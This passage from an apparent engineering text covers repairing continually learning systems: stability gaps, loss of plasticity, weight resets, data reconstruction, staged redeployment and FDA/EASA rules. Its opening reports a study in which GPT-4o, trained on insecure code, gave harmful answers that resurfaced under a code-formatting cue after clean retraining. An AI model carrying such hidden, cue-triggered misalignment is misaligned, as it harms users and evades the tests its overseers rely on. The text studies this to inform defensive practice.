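These experiments mixed clean and poisoned data in one training set. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested clean training that came after the poisoned data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often.

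That is still a low rate, and the later training had clearly helped a lot. Mixing the two kinds of data worked much worse. With 20% insecure code and 80% conversation, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction and less than 0.4% of the time without it. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so the gap isn't all due to the order. Even so, the result is a good reason to clear suspect records out of the replay buffer before training resumes, because leaving them in turns later clean training into mixed training.

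The fault tests should include cues from the bad data, such as its format, source or subject. Even then, a fault that appears in 0.41% of trials has about a 29% chance of not appearing in 300 trials.

### The drop when training restarts

Old abilities can fail temporarily when training starts on new data, even if they are intact at the end. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) named this the stability gap. Researchers had mostly missed it because they tested models only after each round of training. Testing throughout training showed that performance on earlier tasks fell sharply at each change of task and often recovered later. The drop was larger when the tasks were less alike. A restored checkpoint may be especially prone to this drop, since its training jumps from the data of several weeks ago to today's.

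*Chunking* (2023) sets out the usual explanation for the temporary drop in performance on old data when a model starts learning from new data. The model does badly on the unfamiliar data, so its first gradients are large and change its weights a lot, which damages what it learned earlier. Its errors on stored old examples then grow until their gradients move the weights back. The same study found the drop even when the task never changed and the data only arrived in batches.

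Keeping all the old data doesn't prevent the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop in performance in a network trained on the complete data from every task so far, and warns that such drops could be a serious problem in safety-critical uses. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that others have found the gap in language models during continued pre-training.

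Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this gap in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents balanced a pole using four numbers that described its state. Each new task scrambled these numbers differently but kept the physics and rewards the same. Although the agents kept practising every earlier task in equal proportion, all four learning algorithms lost much of their earlier performance after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or fully. The drop remained when the researchers preserved the optimizer variables and replay buffers, so restoring every part of a checkpoint wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

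Pusch and colleagues also tested blends of the weights from before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, the blends did about as well on the first task as the weights at either end, even though performance had collapsed during training. A path between the two sets of weights therefore preserved performance on the first task, but training hadn't followed it. For the other two algorithms, the blends also did badly.

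An operator can avoid exposing users to the drop by training a copy and switching to it once it has recovered. This isn't possible for a flight controller that has to learn in flight, which is one more reason to limit what it can command.

### When a network stops being able to learn

A system may also pass every test but be poor at learning anything new. Loss of plasticity is the decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. It differs from forgetting because the network may still perform its old tasks well.

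Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated this loss of plasticity by turning standard image collections into long sequences of tasks. In one sequence, each task was to tell apart a new pair of ImageNet categories. The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model would achieve. The decline occurred with many network designs and training methods, although penalising large weights slowed it considerably, especially when the researchers also added small random changes. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

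Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting the least useful units in the network. It estimates the usefulness u of unit i with a running average:

uᵢ ← η·uᵢ + (1 − η)·|hᵢ|·Σₖ|wᵢₖ|

Here h is the unit's output, the weights w carry that output to the next layer, and η sets how slowly the average changes. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. The method gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so they don't affect the network's output until training changes those weights. It also protects each new unit from replacement for a while. In a layer of 1,000 units, a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per example would reset one unit every 100 examples. In tests by Dohare and colleagues, the network appeared to keep its ability to learn indefinitely.

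Continual backpropagation could be risky in a system with rarely used safety behaviour. A unit that matters only when an engine fails will look useless after months of normal flying, and the method may reset it. Engineers should therefore include rare emergencies in the tests of older abilities, and repeat those tests as long as the resetting continues.

Researchers are still working out why networks lose plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks with only linear units don't lose it. That suggests nonlinear units contribute to the loss, but without them a network can represent only linear relationships.

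Engineers can test the repaired copy's ability to learn by training it and a brand-new network on the same small, unfamiliar task. If the new network learns much faster, the repaired copy has probably lost plasticity. An earlier checkpoint may do better on this test because it has had less training, and ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this benefit of rollback.

### Losing weights and losing data

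Resetting weights does much less lasting damage when the system still has the experience that shaped them. Nikishin and colleagues showed this in 2022 with reinforcement-learning agents, which tended to overfit their earliest experience and then learn poorly from what came later. The researchers periodically reset the last layers of the network, or in some cases all of it, but kept the replay buffer. Performance fell after each reset but recovered quickly, and the agents generally ended up performing better than agents that were never reset.

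In another of their experiments, an agent trained far too heavily on its first 100 experiences and never properly recovered. In a separate experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly, but a fresh agent learned well from the same data, so the fault was in the original agent's weights.

| | Good data kept | Good data lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights kept** | The system works, and engineers can rebuild it if necessary | The system works, but a reset would erase what it knows |
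| **Weights lost** | Engineers can retrain it, at the cost of computing time | The system has to wait for the same experience to come again |

Relearning can be very slow when the relevant events are rare and the original data is gone. If a maintenance model learned to recognise a type of bearing failure that happens twice a year, and the company has deleted the sensor records, the model could need years to relearn it. Operators should therefore check what data remains, and whether it is clean, before they reset anything.

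Factories often can't store everything. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a learning pipeline for industrial sensor data that replays selected parts of the old data. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, went further and used the model itself as the store. Their method, ReCL, reconstructs old training examples from the weights and mixes them with new data. It relies on a mathematical result about certain trained networks, whose weights θ approximately satisfy

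θ ≈ Σᵢ λᵢ ∇Φ(xᵢ)

where Φ is the network's output, the x are training examples and the λ are scaling factors. ReCL starts with random examples and adjusts them until this sum comes close to the actual weights.

In the earlier version, by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), ReCL reduced forgetting on three public image datasets, including when combined with other continual-learning methods. The theory covers only some networks, and excludes those with bias terms or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The 2026 study adds data from Bosch, the engineering company, including measurements from a high-volume precision-machining process and a live stream of machine data. It reports large performance gains throughout, which is useful evidence that retaining older learning improves predictive maintenance on a real production line. The financial value of these gains depends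 on the factory, because a missed breakdown may cost far more than an unnecessary inspection.

Engineers who use ReCL for repair would need to reconstruct the training data from a checkpoint saved before the fault began, because weights that have learned the fault would presumably produce faulty examples. Reconstruction might also bring back personal data that the operator had promised to delete.

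### Returning in stages

Some parts of a system may not need to learn again. When a factory adds a product, the older products usually still look the same, so *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* treats leaving their detectors fixed as the baseline that further training must improve on. Engineers can gradually resume learning in the parts that need it.

At first, only a copy of the system learns. It receives live inputs, but its outputs don't reach users or control surfaces. Engineers can run the three sets of tests at short intervals and watch the copy go through the stability gap. They can't detect a feedback loop this way, though, because the copy's decisions don't affect the data.

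The learning copy then handles a small share of real cases, while the frozen version handles the rest and provides a comparison. If the copy receives 1% of 10,000 daily cases, it handles 300 in three days. That is enough to find a common fault, but not to detect a parameter that drifts over months. A high-stakes system should start with cases in which a person can reverse a bad decision.

A cap on updates limits how far the version in service can move in a given time. In the two-number example, engineers might allow a distance of 0.1 per day. If the sensor fault returned, its full effect of (0.2, 0.6), a distance of 0.63, would take about a week to enter the system. The useful change of 0.5 in *a* would take five days. The cap gives engineers time to notice a fault, but it doesn't make small updates safe. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that the size of the parameter change did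 not predict forgetting.

Engineers should write the rule for stopping before the trial starts, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. One possible rule is to freeze learning at the third failure within 300 trials. This would stop a good system, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, only about 0.4% of the time. It would stop a system with a 3% failure rate more than 99% of the time, but one with a 1% rate only 58% of the time. A single failure should be enough if it could injure someone. The rule should also name the checkpoint to restore and bar training on data collected since that checkpoint until someone has examined it.

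*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that automates part of this process for factories. Every week it checks whether performance has fallen too far, equipment has changed or enough new data has arrived. If any of these has happened, it trains several candidates, tests them on past data and advances only the best. One of its two models depends on the other, and the system retrains the dependent model only after the first has passed its test. The same order makes sense after a repair, because a model trained on another model's faulty output will need retraining once engineers fix that other model.

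### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

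The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed in operation, so it does not cover a controller that learns in flight, like the NF-15B's. Engineers can still use data collected by an aircraft to train a new version on the ground, but that version would need to be approved as a design change.
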